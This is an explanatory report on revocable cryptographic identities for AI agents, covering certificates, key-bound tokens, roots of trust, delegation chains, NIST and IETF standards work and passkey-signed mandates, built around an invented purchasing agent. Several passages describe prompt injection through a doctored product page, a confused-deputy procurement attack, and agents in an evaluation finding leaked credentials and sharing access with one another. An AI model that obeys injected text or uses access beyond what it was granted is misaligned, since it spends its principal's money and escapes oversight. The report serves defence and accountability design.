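# Revocable identities for AI agents: roots of trust, revocation and human control

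## What it means to give an AI agent an identity that can be withdrawn

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through tools and online services with limited human supervision. It may answer email, query databases, run code or buy things, and some agents start other agents to handle parts of a task. Every service that an agent contacts has to decide whether to let it act. A cryptographic identity helps the service decide by providing a credential, which is signed data that states who the agent is or what it may do. The service can check the signature without any earlier contact with the agent and without trusting the network between them. The identity is revocable if the issuer, the party that signed the credential, can cancel it before it expires.

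Most AI agents don't yet have an identity of their own. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products, that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that several programs use to access the same service, and the rest lend them the credentials of human staff. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, that shared credentials destroy accountability because nobody can tell afterwards who acted. Shared credentials also make it harder to withdraw a single agent's access. If twelve agents share a key, cancelling it stops all twelve, which gives a company a reason to delay.

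This report uses one invented example throughout. A maker of laboratory instruments runs a purchasing agent. Anna Weber, the purchasing manager, has approved it to buy consumables for up to €5,000 an order until 31 March. One morning the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent and passes on part of its authority, allowing the sub-agent to place orders of up to €2,000 each with one outside supplier until six that evening. The company, through Weber, is the principal, the party on whose behalf both agents act. The supplier is the relying party because it checks the credentials before it accepts an order. The signed grants from Weber to the purchasing agent and from the purchasing agent to the sub-agent form a delegation chain.

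Existing protocols handle parts of this traffic. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists the checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the transaction's contents.

The supplier needs to know which agent this claims to be (identification), whether the message really comes from that agent (authentication), whether the agent may place this order (authorisation), and who is answerable if something goes wrong (accountability). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a NIST project on agents, separates the same questions. It includes non-repudiation under accountability, which means that a party cannot credibly deny an action it signed. A scheme can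 handle one question well and the next badly, and a good deal of confusion about agent identity comes from assuming that an authenticated agent is also authorised.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair is two mathematically linked values that a computer generates together. The holder keeps the private key *sk* secret and gives the public key *pk* to anyone who wants it. To sign an order *m*, the sub-agent's software computes a signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The supplier then runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*), which returns yes or no. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes, and changing one digit of the order makes the check fail. A pass proves only that a party with access to *sk* signed exactly this data. That party might be the sub-agent, a second copy of it, or a thief who took the key file.

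The supplier still has to find out whose key *pk* is. It can learn this from a certificate, which binds a public key to a named subject under an issuer's signature. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for the common X.509 certificate format, calls this issuer a certification authority. The signed contents also include a serial number and a limited lifetime. Because the signature exposes any tampering, certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage. Certificates are public, so anyone can present one, and the sub-agent therefore has to produce a fresh signature with the matching private key to prove that the certificate is its own.

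A certificate is only as reliable as the check its issuer made before signing it. RFC 5280 allows the issuer to test whether the subject holds the private key, to ask to see the key, or simply to accept the subject's assertion that it holds the key. Two valid certificates can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence.

### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

Permission to act often comes separately, in an access token, which is a string that an authorisation server issues with the approval of whoever controls the resource. The simplest kind is the bearer token, which *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that any possessor can use in any way that any other possessor can, without proving control of a key.

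The receiving server checks whether the token is genuine, current and sufficient for the request, but nothing in the request ties the token to the sender. Someone who copies the token from a log file therefore has the agent's access until the token expires (the sample token in RFC 6750 lasts 3,600 seconds) or until the issuer revokes it and the server learns of the revocation. Such theft is routine. NIST notes that API keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, and *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) reports that recent incidents at major cloud providers depended on stealing, altering or forging identity tokens.

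A key-bound token closes most of that gap, because a thief who has only the token can't use it. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the agent signs a short proof with its private key when it asks for a token, and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. Every later request needs a new signed proof that covers the type of request, the web address, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token. The server receiving the request checks that the key behind the proof matches the key tied to the token. It can also require the proof to include an unpredictable value it has just supplied, which stops an attacker from preparing proofs in advance.

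In this scheme, the proof covers the request's type and address but not its body, so the quantity and price of an order are unsigned. The encrypted connection protects them in transit, but a supplier that later wants evidence of what the agent ordered needs a signature on the order itself.

The other limit, which is harder to fix, is that an attacker who runs code inside the client program can use the key to sign things without stealing it. For browser applications, Fett and colleagues think there is most likely no feasible defence at that layer, and they leave the problem out of scope. The problem is much the same when an attacker talks an agent into placing the wrong order, because the agent's key still signs the order as designed.

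### Why every chain ends in something accepted without proof

Suppose the supplier trusts the sub-agent's key because the company's issuing service certified it, and trusts the issuing service because the company's root key certified that. The supplier still needs a reason to trust the root key. Another key could certify it, but then the supplier would need a reason to trust that key, and a finite chain must end at a key that no other key has certified. Letting the last key sign its own certificate doesn't help, because anyone can make a certificate in the company's name in about a minute, with a signature that checks out against the key inside it.

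The verifier must therefore begin with a root of trust, which is a key, device or authority that it accepts without further proof and from which it derives all other trust in the scheme. NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." Certificate standards use the term trust anchor, and Cooper writes that the anchor reached the verifier by "some trustworthy out-of-band procedure", meaning a route outside the protocol. For the supplier, this might mean that an employee loaded the company's root key when the account was opened, after phoning a number she already had.

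RFC 5280 treats the choice of trust anchor as a matter of policy and specifies the same validation procedure whichever anchor the verifier picks. Checking signatures therefore can't determine where the root for AI agents should lie. It also can't detect a bad root, since everything signed beneath one still verifies.

### The model, the running agent, the key and the principal

"The agent's identity" can refer to several things that change independently. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority delegated by a principal. When discussing withdrawal, it helps to distinguish the key too.

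| What changes | In the purchasing example | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the underlying model overnight | Instructions, key, Weber's approval |
| Running agent | The process crashes and restarts, or someone edits its instructions | Model, key, Weber's approval |
| Key | The company replaces the key on schedule, or a thief copies it | Model, instructions, Weber's approval |
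| Principal | Weber leaves the company, or the company sells the division | Model, running process, key |

People disagree about how much of this an identity scheme has to track. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that courts can assign responsibility by asking who possessed the key and who delegated the authority, without deciding whether the AI stayed "the same" over time. An investigator traces the signature to a token, then follows the delegation chain back to a human principal.

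That seems right for liability, but it is a weaker basis for deciding in advance whether to accept an order, because a new model behind an old key may behave quite differently from the one Weber approved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that model developers should signal material changes such as fine-tuning, and that deployers should then renew the agent's attestation, the signed evidence about the hardware and software in which an agent or its key resides. It also recommends non-transferable credentials with a stated scope and time limit.

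### The supplier's check, step by step

The company has used its root key to sign a certificate for its issuing service, and the issuing service has certified three keys, which belong to Weber, the purchasing agent and the sub-agent. Weber has signed the first grant, and the purchasing agent has signed the second, narrower one. At 11 a.m. the sub-agent orders €1,800 of pipette tips, signs the order, and attaches the certificates and both grants.

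The supplier's server first verifies the order's signature against the sub-agent's public key. It also checks the timestamp and order number, because otherwise someone could record a validly signed order and resend it, and the server would accept it twice.

The server then checks the certificate chain. RFC 5280 requires that the trust anchor issued the first certificate, that the subject of each certificate issued the next, and that the last certificate is the one being validated. The sub-agent's chain has two certificates. The root key signed the issuing service's certificate, and the issuing service signed the sub-agent's. The server checks Weber's key and the purchasing agent's key the same way, because it needs both to verify the grants. It then confirms that the holder of the first grant signed the second.

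Checking expiry is the easy part. Every certificate in the chain and every grant must be within its dates. The sub-agent's authority expires at six, so an order it places at seven fails even though Weber's approval is valid for months more.

The supplier's server next checks whether the credential has been revoked. The credential includes its expiry date, but it cannot show that it has been revoked, because the issuer signed it before anyone decided to revoke it. The server therefore has to ask the issuer or consult a recent list of revoked serial numbers. RFC 5280 gives typical reasons for revocation, such as a changed name, an employee's departure, or a key that somebody has or may have stolen. Revocation does not stop the agent's process, and the agent's key still produces signatures that pass the first check. Revocation only affects whether relying parties accept those signatures, so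 a supplier that skips this check or uses yesterday's list will go on filling orders.

Last, the server compares the order with what the grants permit. If *A*₁ is the set of actions Weber allowed and *A*₂ the set the purchasing agent passed on, the sub-agent may take only actions in both sets, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂. An order for €1,800 of consumables from this supplier qualifies. If the purchasing agent had written €10,000 into the second grant, Weber's €5,000 limit would still apply. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that an AI model choosing how much authority to pass on may choose badly, but cryptographic limits can stop it from passing on more than it has. The survey also notes that the services enforce those limits, so the grants in this example would restrict nothing if the supplier's software didn't read them.

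This version is tidier than current practice. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain of agents trace authority back to the human who gave it. Today a supplier would more likely receive a single token from the company's authorisation server, perhaps with separate fields for the principal and the acting agent, and would have to rely on that server for any delegation between the two.

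### Why agents strain schemes built for people and fixed programs

AI agents break the assumptions behind both login systems for people and credentials for ordinary software. Login systems assume that each identity has one body and that the person is present when a session starts. Software credentials assume that a program follows its code, so a reviewer can work out roughly what it will do with its access.

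An operator can copy an AI agent's model, software image or API key any number of times, and nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies. If two copies of a sub-agent hold the same key file, a supplier sees them as one customer. Revoking the key cuts off both, even if only one misbehaved.

Agents also delegate to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may start sub-agents or extend delegation chains in ways their operators cannot always see. If the one agent Weber approved delegates to another and there is no record of that second grant, she may not know that there is anything else to revoke.

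The deepest difficulty is that agents act on what they read. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text where the agent will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. The guidance gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the purchasing example, a doctored product page could include a notice to visiting agents that the usual pipette tips are discontinued and that a substitute at three times the price is the approved replacement. If the sub-agent acts on this and keeps the order under €2,000, the order passes all five of the supplier's checks.

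The Australian Signals Directorate describes a harsher scenario, also about procurement. An organisation gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a party with real authority that someone else has tricked into using it. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that a strong identity can delay detection when the access behind it is too wide. The guidance still recommends giving each agent its own keys and refusing any key missing from a trusted registry, as well as keeping permissions narrow. More generally, Otsuka and colleagues write that current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of identity without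 examining its content, which is the model, its instructions and its next intention.

The faster an agent acts, the more money can be lost before a withdrawal takes effect. An agent that places an €1,800 order every five seconds can place 120 in ten minutes, worth €216,000, without exceeding its limit on any single order. A cap on total spending would help, but each supplier can count only its own orders. *Provable Authority* proposes a shared record that sets aside part of the total before each transaction and then issues a single-use credential. Without such a safeguard, the loss depends largely on how quickly a person notices the problem and how quickly the withdrawal reaches every relying party.

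Such a scheme has four main candidates for its root of trust. One is the organisation that runs the agent, which already issues credentials to its staff and software. Another is a named person, like Weber, whose signature would authorise the agent. A third is attested hardware; NIST's *Roots of Trust* explains that designers often put roots in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with them. The fourth is a public ledger, where an agent can hold an identifier that no single authority issues. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) takes this approach. Supporters of the four disagree about what happens when an attacker captures the root, how long a withdrawn identity keeps working, which other agents lose their authority along with it, whether work already under way stops, and whether the people in charge can use the control in time.

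## The organisation as the root: agents as managed workloads

A company that runs AI agents usually runs many other programs already, and it has systems for giving each one a credential, limiting what it can access and shutting it off. Engineers call these running programs workloads. The case for making the organisation the root of trust is that an AI agent is one more workload, so the company should manage it with its existing systems rather than wait for new ones.

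The case for making the company the root of trust is strong. The company controls the machines on which the purchasing agent runs, so it can inspect the program before vouching for it. It employs Weber and knows when she leaves. A supplier with an unpaid invoice will pursue the company, whoever or whatever placed the order. The company can also withdraw the agent's identity at any hour without asking a hardware maker or the operators of a ledger. None of this needs new cryptography. In their August post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that existing protocols offer ways to identify and authorise agents inside a company.

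### From registration to retirement

The company first registers the agent in its directory with an identifier, a purpose, a set of permissions, an end date and a named owner. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a team skips most of this to meet a deadline and runs a procurement agent on an existing service account (a login meant for software) with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors flag orders that breach policy. The agent has also renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Investigators have only chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, and the agent has no named sponsor who could explain what it was supposed to do.

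The agent then needs its first credential. If it has to present a password to get one, someone must store that password where the agent can read it, and the company again has to guard a secret in a file. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for workload identity. SPIRE, software that implements it, avoids the need for a stored password by examining the running program.

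An administrator writes an entry that pairs an identifier with the properties a program must have to receive it. A SPIRE helper program runs on each machine and proves that machine's identity to a central server, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider. When the purchasing agent starts, it contacts the helper over a local connection without presenting a secret. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process and look up its properties, such as its user account and software image. If they match the entry, the helper gives the agent a private key and a certificate signed by the server. The certificate expires after an hour by default, so a stolen copy is only useful for a short time. The helper replaces the agent's certificate before it expires.

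This check covers where the program came from. The properties that SPIRE examines stay the same if a doctored product page misleads the agent, or if the vendor replaces a model that the agent calls over the internet. Ten copies of the purchasing agent with the same image match the same entry. Each receives its own key but the same identifier, so the identifier does not distinguish them. A sub-agent that runs inside the purchasing agent's process has no separate identity, because the operating system reports only one process. The company can fix this by starting each sub-agent as a separate program with its own entry, though this takes engineering work and adds delay.

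OAuth, the family of standards behind the access tokens described earlier, has a similar ambiguity. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes a discussion of this at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. She writes that OAuth's client identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. This matters because, as Sharif (2026) points out in *Agent Identity Framework*, revocation in OAuth affects the client and not the individual agents running under it.

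The purchasing agent can use its certificate to prove which program it is, but to act for Weber it also needs a token. OAuth's token-exchange standard provides one that names them both. The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens, one representing Weber and one representing itself. If company policy lets the agent act for her, the server issues a new token with Weber as the subject and the agent, in a separate field, as the actor. The server can limit this token to one service and to fewer permissions than Weber has. The standard also allows a token that names only the user, but if the company chooses this option, its logs will show the agent's orders under Weber's name, including orders she never saw.

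If the sub-agent then makes its own exchange, the new token names the sub-agent as the actor and can list the purchasing agent beneath it as an earlier one. Under the standard, the earlier names are only a record, and services may not base access decisions on them. The supplier therefore has to rely on the authorisation server to have narrowed the permissions at every step. Fisher and Galluzzo point to two extensions that would help. Rich Authorization Requests let a client ask for something as specific as one order under €2,000. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry the limits of an authorisation along a chain of calls. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* raises a further case, in which an agent may also act for several principals within one task. A single broad token would then make it unclear who had authorised what.

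When Weber's approval ends, the company has to remove the agent from every service where it has an account. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard set of messages that a company's directory can use to create, change and delete accounts in connected services, so one change in the directory reaches all of them. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM could be used to revoke agents' identities, but note that it doesn't authenticate anyone or grant access. Deleting an account doesn't necessarily cancel a token the agent already holds. SCIM also reaches only the services the company has connected, so an API key that a developer pasted into a configuration file keeps working.

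The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, has listed what goes wrong when companies neglect this last stage. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes identities that outlive their agents, dormant credentials that an attacker can exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities grow while its level of authorisation stays the same. Giving the purchasing agent a better model would be an example of drift, and a company that wants to catch it has to schedule the review itself.

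### What NIST proposed, and what it has done since

In February 2026 Booth and colleagues proposed a project in which NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would apply these standards to agents, using commercially available products. Besides SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM, they listed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data, as a candidate. They suggested demonstrating the standards in everyday office work, security analysis and software development. The final product would be a practice guide with worked examples.

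The concept paper raises much of what matters for revocation as questions to readers. It asks how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. It also asks how to bind an agent's identity to a human identity, so that a person can authorise what the agent does, and whether the data in the agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task.

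The project would concentrate on agents inside enterprises, where "greater control and visibility" is possible, and would not at first address external agents from untrusted sources. Its scope therefore includes the instrument maker's management of its purchasing agent, but mostly excludes the supplier's problem of receiving an order from a program that someone else runs.

The paper drew more than 600 formal replies, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports his estimate of around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. He said that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, with more favouring adaptation. This is useful evidence of what the industry is prepared to build, though many who answer such a call already sell or run products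 based on the existing standards.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) makes a serious argument for the other camp. It calls OAuth and similar protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for short-lived agents that work in groups, because the protocols were designed for human users or fixed machine identities. A respondent writing as astral100 (2026) endorsed the enterprise focus but asked NIST to add decentralised identifiers for agents on open networks.

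NIST has since moved part of the way towards its critics. In their August post, Fisher and Galluzzo kept the existing standards as the foundation but conceded that those standards need to evolve. In September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. In October Booth (2026) published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, with minimal, temporary and revocable access and a log that it cannot alter. The principles cover consumer as well as enterprise uses, a wider scope than the concept paper's.

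NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term for AI that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use.) NIST has principles and a planned demonstration, but it hasn't yet published a tested design that a company could copy.

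### The IETF drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and each version expires after at most six months. A draft's presence on the IETF's site therefore does not mean that the IETF endorses it, although vendors sometimes write as if it does.

The draft that has advanced furthest, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), supports the workload view. In it, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, define no new protocol but describe how to apply or extend existing ones. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the March version classifies agents as workloads, gives each exactly one identifier, which may come from SPIFFE, and calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". SecureW2's title overstates the draft's standing, because the IETF hasn't approved it. The IETF's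 working group on workload identity has since adopted the text and continues it under a new name, according to the original draft's status page, but adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on it. The draft is also intended as informational guidance.

Other authors have posted individual proposals that no working group has adopted. Sharif would keep OAuth but add a signed "passport" for each running agent and a signature on every operation, so that a company could revoke one instance without affecting the others. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) covers how to record who delegated what to whom. The IETF held an exploratory session on that subject at the meeting Flanagan attended.

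### How many agent tools still use static keys

Practice lags far behind these documents. For its *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, the security company Astrix examined 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools and data. It found that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on static secrets such as long-lived API keys, and only 8.5% use OAuth. These are published code repositories, many of them probably hobby projects, and Astrix didn't weight them by number of users, so the figures are better evidence of what developers write by default than of what large companies run.

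Static secrets also leak. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting them, counted about 29 million new secrets in public commits on the code-sharing site GitHub during 2025 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*). Around 24,000 were in configuration files for MCP. The larger figure covers all kinds of software, so it is evidence of a habit that agent developers have inherited rather than of damage done by agents.

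For his own survey, Sharif examined more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity verification, message signing or replay protection. That figure measures whether an agent can trust the server's answers, not how many servers ask agents for a static key, so quoting the two surveys together conflates different problems.

An agent can itself search for leaked keys. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited access may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Biometric Update reports that the agents discovered working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. The credentials they found would still have worked even if a company had given each agent a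 SPIFFE identity and revoked it promptly.

This is consistent with the case for managed workloads, whose supporters want to get rid of static keys, but it shows that the benefit depends on actually removing them. Setting up SPIRE takes a platform team, while a developer can paste in a key in a minute. A commenter from the software company Atsign, replying to NIST's August post, observed that developers fall into these habits because they are in a hurry and the insecure route is the quickest, and that guidance won't change that.

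### Where the company's authority stops

The main objection to this view, which would apply even if every company did all of this well, is that a company's root key is not automatically trusted outside the company. All of the instrument maker's internal systems accept its root key because its administrators configured them to, but the supplier's systems will not until the supplier decides to trust it. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, another individual IETF draft, that existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain and few steps of delegation, while agents increasingly work across organisations.

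Supporters reply that organisations can federate, agreeing to accept each other's identities while each keeps its own root. With SPIFFE, the company publishes its current root public keys at an agreed address, and the supplier's systems fetch them regularly. The supplier accepts those keys only for identifiers in the company's own domain, so neither the company nor a thief who steals its issuing key can vouch for another customer's agents.

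Permissions can cross the boundary in a similar way. Fisher and Galluzzo mention an emerging standard for this, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. The purchasing software asks the company's identity service for a short-lived signed statement addressed to the supplier's authorisation server. The statement names Weber and the client acting for her. The supplier's server verifies the signature, applies its own rules and issues its own token. The company can end the arrangement by issuing no more statements, and the supplier can end it by refusing to accept them, although a token the supplier has already issued may last a little longer.

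For the purchasing example, this is nearly enough. The supplier already has a contract with the company and mostly needs to know that the company stands behind the order and will pay. It does not need to inspect the company's SPIRE entries, and it may not need Weber's name. Flanagan observes that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and she worries that shared identifiers will let different services link one person's activities. The company could address that concern by giving each supplier a different pseudonym for Weber and keeping the record that links them to Weber private.

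Federation becomes harder as the number of partners grows. If 200 buyers each deal with the same 500 suppliers, they need 100,000 separate arrangements. A shared federation operator would cut that to 700 enrolments, but everyone would then have to trust the operator, which would itself become a root of trust.

Longer chains are the more serious difficulty. Suppose the supplier's agent asks a distributor's agent to ship the pipette tips directly. The distributor has an arrangement with the supplier but none with the instrument maker. It can either take the supplier's word that the original order was properly authorised or ask to see Weber's grant, for which no production-ready standard exists. A commenter from the company Hushmesh wrote under NIST's August post that an agent inherits the trust boundary of the organisation that runs it, including its operators, key management and policy systems,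 and that these dependencies accumulate as agents from different organisations work together. If, for illustration, each organisation independently has a 2% chance of a careless or compromised issuer, a chain through five of them has a 1 − 0.98⁵ chance, or nearly 10%, of including at least one. Contracts between neighbours in the chain settle who pays for a mistake, but they don't help the distributor spot one before shipping.

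Federation also requires an organisation at each end, and a private customer's shopping agent may not have one. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that businesses have little or no control over the identities of consumers' agents. A business may not even be able to tell an agent from its user if the two share a login. The AI vendor could vouch for agents it hosts, but it knows only which account started the agent, not whether the account holder may act for an elderly parent or a small firm. Public infrastructure has the same gap. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that in November Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing infrastructure supports the checks a service should make before it lets an agent act. She rated it strong at authenticating the person who approves an action and weak at proving that someone may represent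 a company. She said the means to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority are still "to be built".

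## A named person as the root: mandates, approvals and state-issued agent codes

A private customer's shopping agent may have no company behind it, and a company's signature on an order does not show which employee agreed to let a program spend money. Supporters of a human root would deal with both problems by starting the delegation chain with a person. The supplier would accept the sub-agent's order because Anna Weber had signed for it with a key only she can use, and would refuse orders after she withdrew her approval.

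### The case for tracing every agent to a person

*The Human Root of Trust* (2026), a framework dedicated to the public domain in February, rests on one principle: "Every agent must trace to a human." It presents this as a moral claim, not a technical requirement. It argues that bank accounts, contracts and API keys all rely on the assumption that one person is behind each, and that agents have broken this assumption. Some agents have no accountable person. Others are tied only to a username or API key, which somebody can steal, share or invent. For others, the service has verified the person but has no record of what her agent did or whether she had allowed it.

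A named person is useful because she can answer for what happened. Weber can explain what she meant to permit, and she will probably take more care before signing if she knows someone may ask. The procurement agent in Bradshaw's hypothetical case had nobody who could give such an explanation. The Estonian lawyer Peeter P. Mõtsküla, in *tehisaruagendid vajavad kaelarihmu, mitte passe* ("AI agents need collars, not passports"), recalls a rule from an old IBM training manual that a computer must never make management decisions, because nobody can hold it accountable. A court can hold a company accountable, but the company may dissolve. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, consider an agent that lodges a claim with a government after its deployer has ceased to exist, which leaves officials with no legal person to bear the loss.

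The framework has three parts. Before an agent may act, its principal must prove that she is a single, real person and not a company. She then authorises the agent from a device whose security chip generates a private key and never releases it, so her approval includes evidence of the device she used. A policy layer checks each action against her authorisation before it takes effect, then signs a receipt stating what happened, when, and under whose authority. The paper gives no further detail and invites cryptographers to write the protocol.

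### What proof of a unique human costs in privacy

The framework calls for a proof of humanity that is biometric and globally unique. To check that Weber has not already enrolled under another name, a system has to compare her face, iris or fingerprint with some record of everyone enrolled before her. If that record leaks, she can't replace her iris as she could a stolen key. The framework also calls for a method that preserves privacy by proving humanness without necessarily revealing identity. It describes the infrastructure for this as already existing, but names no system and doesn't examine what one would have to store.

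Even a perfect method of hiding Weber's identity would conflict with the purpose of the scheme, because the supplier would have nobody to invoice or sue. Some party must therefore be able to reveal who she is. Blycha and colleagues suggest a registrar, which would keep names out of the public record and disclose the person behind an agent only as the law provides. Suppliers and strangers would learn little, but the registrar could still link all of one person's agents.

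*The Human Root of Trust* also allows a less intrusive method that uses the face and fingerprint readers in people's phones. The phone compares the face or fingerprint with a template stored on the device, so this method needs no worldwide database. But a match shows only that the person holding the phone is someone who enrolled on it. One person can enrol on ten phones, so this method does not provide the global uniqueness that the framework requires elsewhere.

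For most purchases that doesn't matter. A website that gives each newcomer a free trial has reason to check whether one person holds a thousand accounts, but the supplier doesn't mind if Weber has two. It needs to know who approved the order and who will pay. A strong ordinary login can establish who approved the order without global biometric enrolment.

### A mandate signed with a passkey

*Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026), the most detailed design for a human root, uses an ordinary login and treats proof of personhood as a separate problem. It proposes an equivalent of passkeys for agents. A passkey is a key pair that a phone or laptop creates for one website, and its owner typically unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The browser determines which site each key may sign for, so even a convincing fake site gets nothing useful. An agent can't operate a passkey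 because every signature needs a human gesture.

Because an attacker may already have misled the agent, the design keeps the private keys away from the model and any program the model starts. A separate background program, the authenticator, holds the keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. It creates a different key for each pairing of agent and service, so the purchasing agent's key for the pipette supplier doesn't work at the company's bank. The runtime, which is the software that launched the agent, reads the supplier's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. Text that misleads the model therefore can't change which site a signature is valid for.

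Weber sets the agent's limits in a mandate. The authenticator shows her a draft in plain language on her computer or phone, and she signs it with her passkey. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from a website. Here the challenge is the hash of the mandate, *c* = H(*M*), so existing passkeys can sign mandates unmodified. Weber's mandate might contain the following.

| What the mandate states | Weber's version |
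|---|---|
| The agent's key | A fingerprint of the purchasing agent's key for this supplier |
| The authenticator, and a minimum grade of protection for its keys | The company's server, with keys in dedicated secure hardware |
| Permitted services | The laboratory supplier |
| Permitted actions | Order consumables for up to €5,000 an order; change the delivery address |
| Actions that need fresh approval | Orders above €3,000; any change of delivery address |
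| Whether the agent may delegate | Yes |
| Expiry | 31 March |

The supplier checks Weber's signature, the mandate and the evidence about the agent's key. It then stores the agent's public key under her account as a credential it can revoke without locking her out.

One weakness is that people cannot read a hash, so Weber has to rely on the text on her screen to know what she is signing. Software that displayed €500 while hashing a mandate for €5,000 would obtain a valid signature for the larger sum. She therefore still has to trust the program that displays the prompt, even though the design removes the need to trust the agent.

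### "Within mandate" and "a human approved this"

When the sub-agent or the purchasing agent places an order, the authenticator signs a small data structure. It includes the supplier's address, a one-time challenge from the supplier, the hash of the mandate, a counter that rises with every signature, the action, and two yes-or-no flags. The flag *mb* means the agent is acting within its mandate, and *ha* means a human has approved this particular action.

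For an €1,800 order of pipette tips, the authenticator compares the order with the mandate, sets *mb* and signs, without showing Weber anything. For a €4,200 order of filters, it sends a summary to her phone, and she approves by signing the hash of the data structure with her passkey. Because the structure contains this order and the supplier's one-time challenge, nobody can reuse her approval for another order. The supplier can check both flags itself by comparing the action with the mandate and verifying Weber's signature.

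Ordinary logs don't clearly distinguish these two kinds of consent. If the company disputes an invoice, *mb* alone shows that Weber agreed weeks ago to orders of this kind, while *ha* shows that she agreed to this one. But *ha* doesn't show that she read the summary, and Santhanalakshmi Ganesan says user studies are needed to find out whether people review such prompts carefully.

If the counter ever fails to rise, the supplier has reason to suspect that the key was copied, and the design calls for revocation. If all checks pass, the supplier issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

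The purchasing agent can hand a narrower task to the sub-agent under a child mandate, which may not add services or actions, last longer than its parent, or accept weaker protection for keys. For example, the purchasing agent could issue a child mandate for orders of up to €2,000 from this supplier until six o'clock, but not one for €10,000. The rule omits the list of actions that need fresh approval. Unless an implementation passes that list down too, the sub-agent could change the delivery address without Weber's consent, which the purchasing agent would have needed.

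### What revokes the credential

Any of five events revokes an agent's credential in this design: the mandate expires, an administrator cancels it, the company's identity service revokes the session, the agent's environment fails a repeated check of its hardware or software, or the chain of action records breaks. The authenticator subscribes to revocation messages from the identity service and destroys the corresponding keys when one arrives. This goes further than ordinary certificate revocation, which leaves the agent's key working. Destroying the key should also disable any key-bound tokens the supplier has already issued, because each use needs a new signature.

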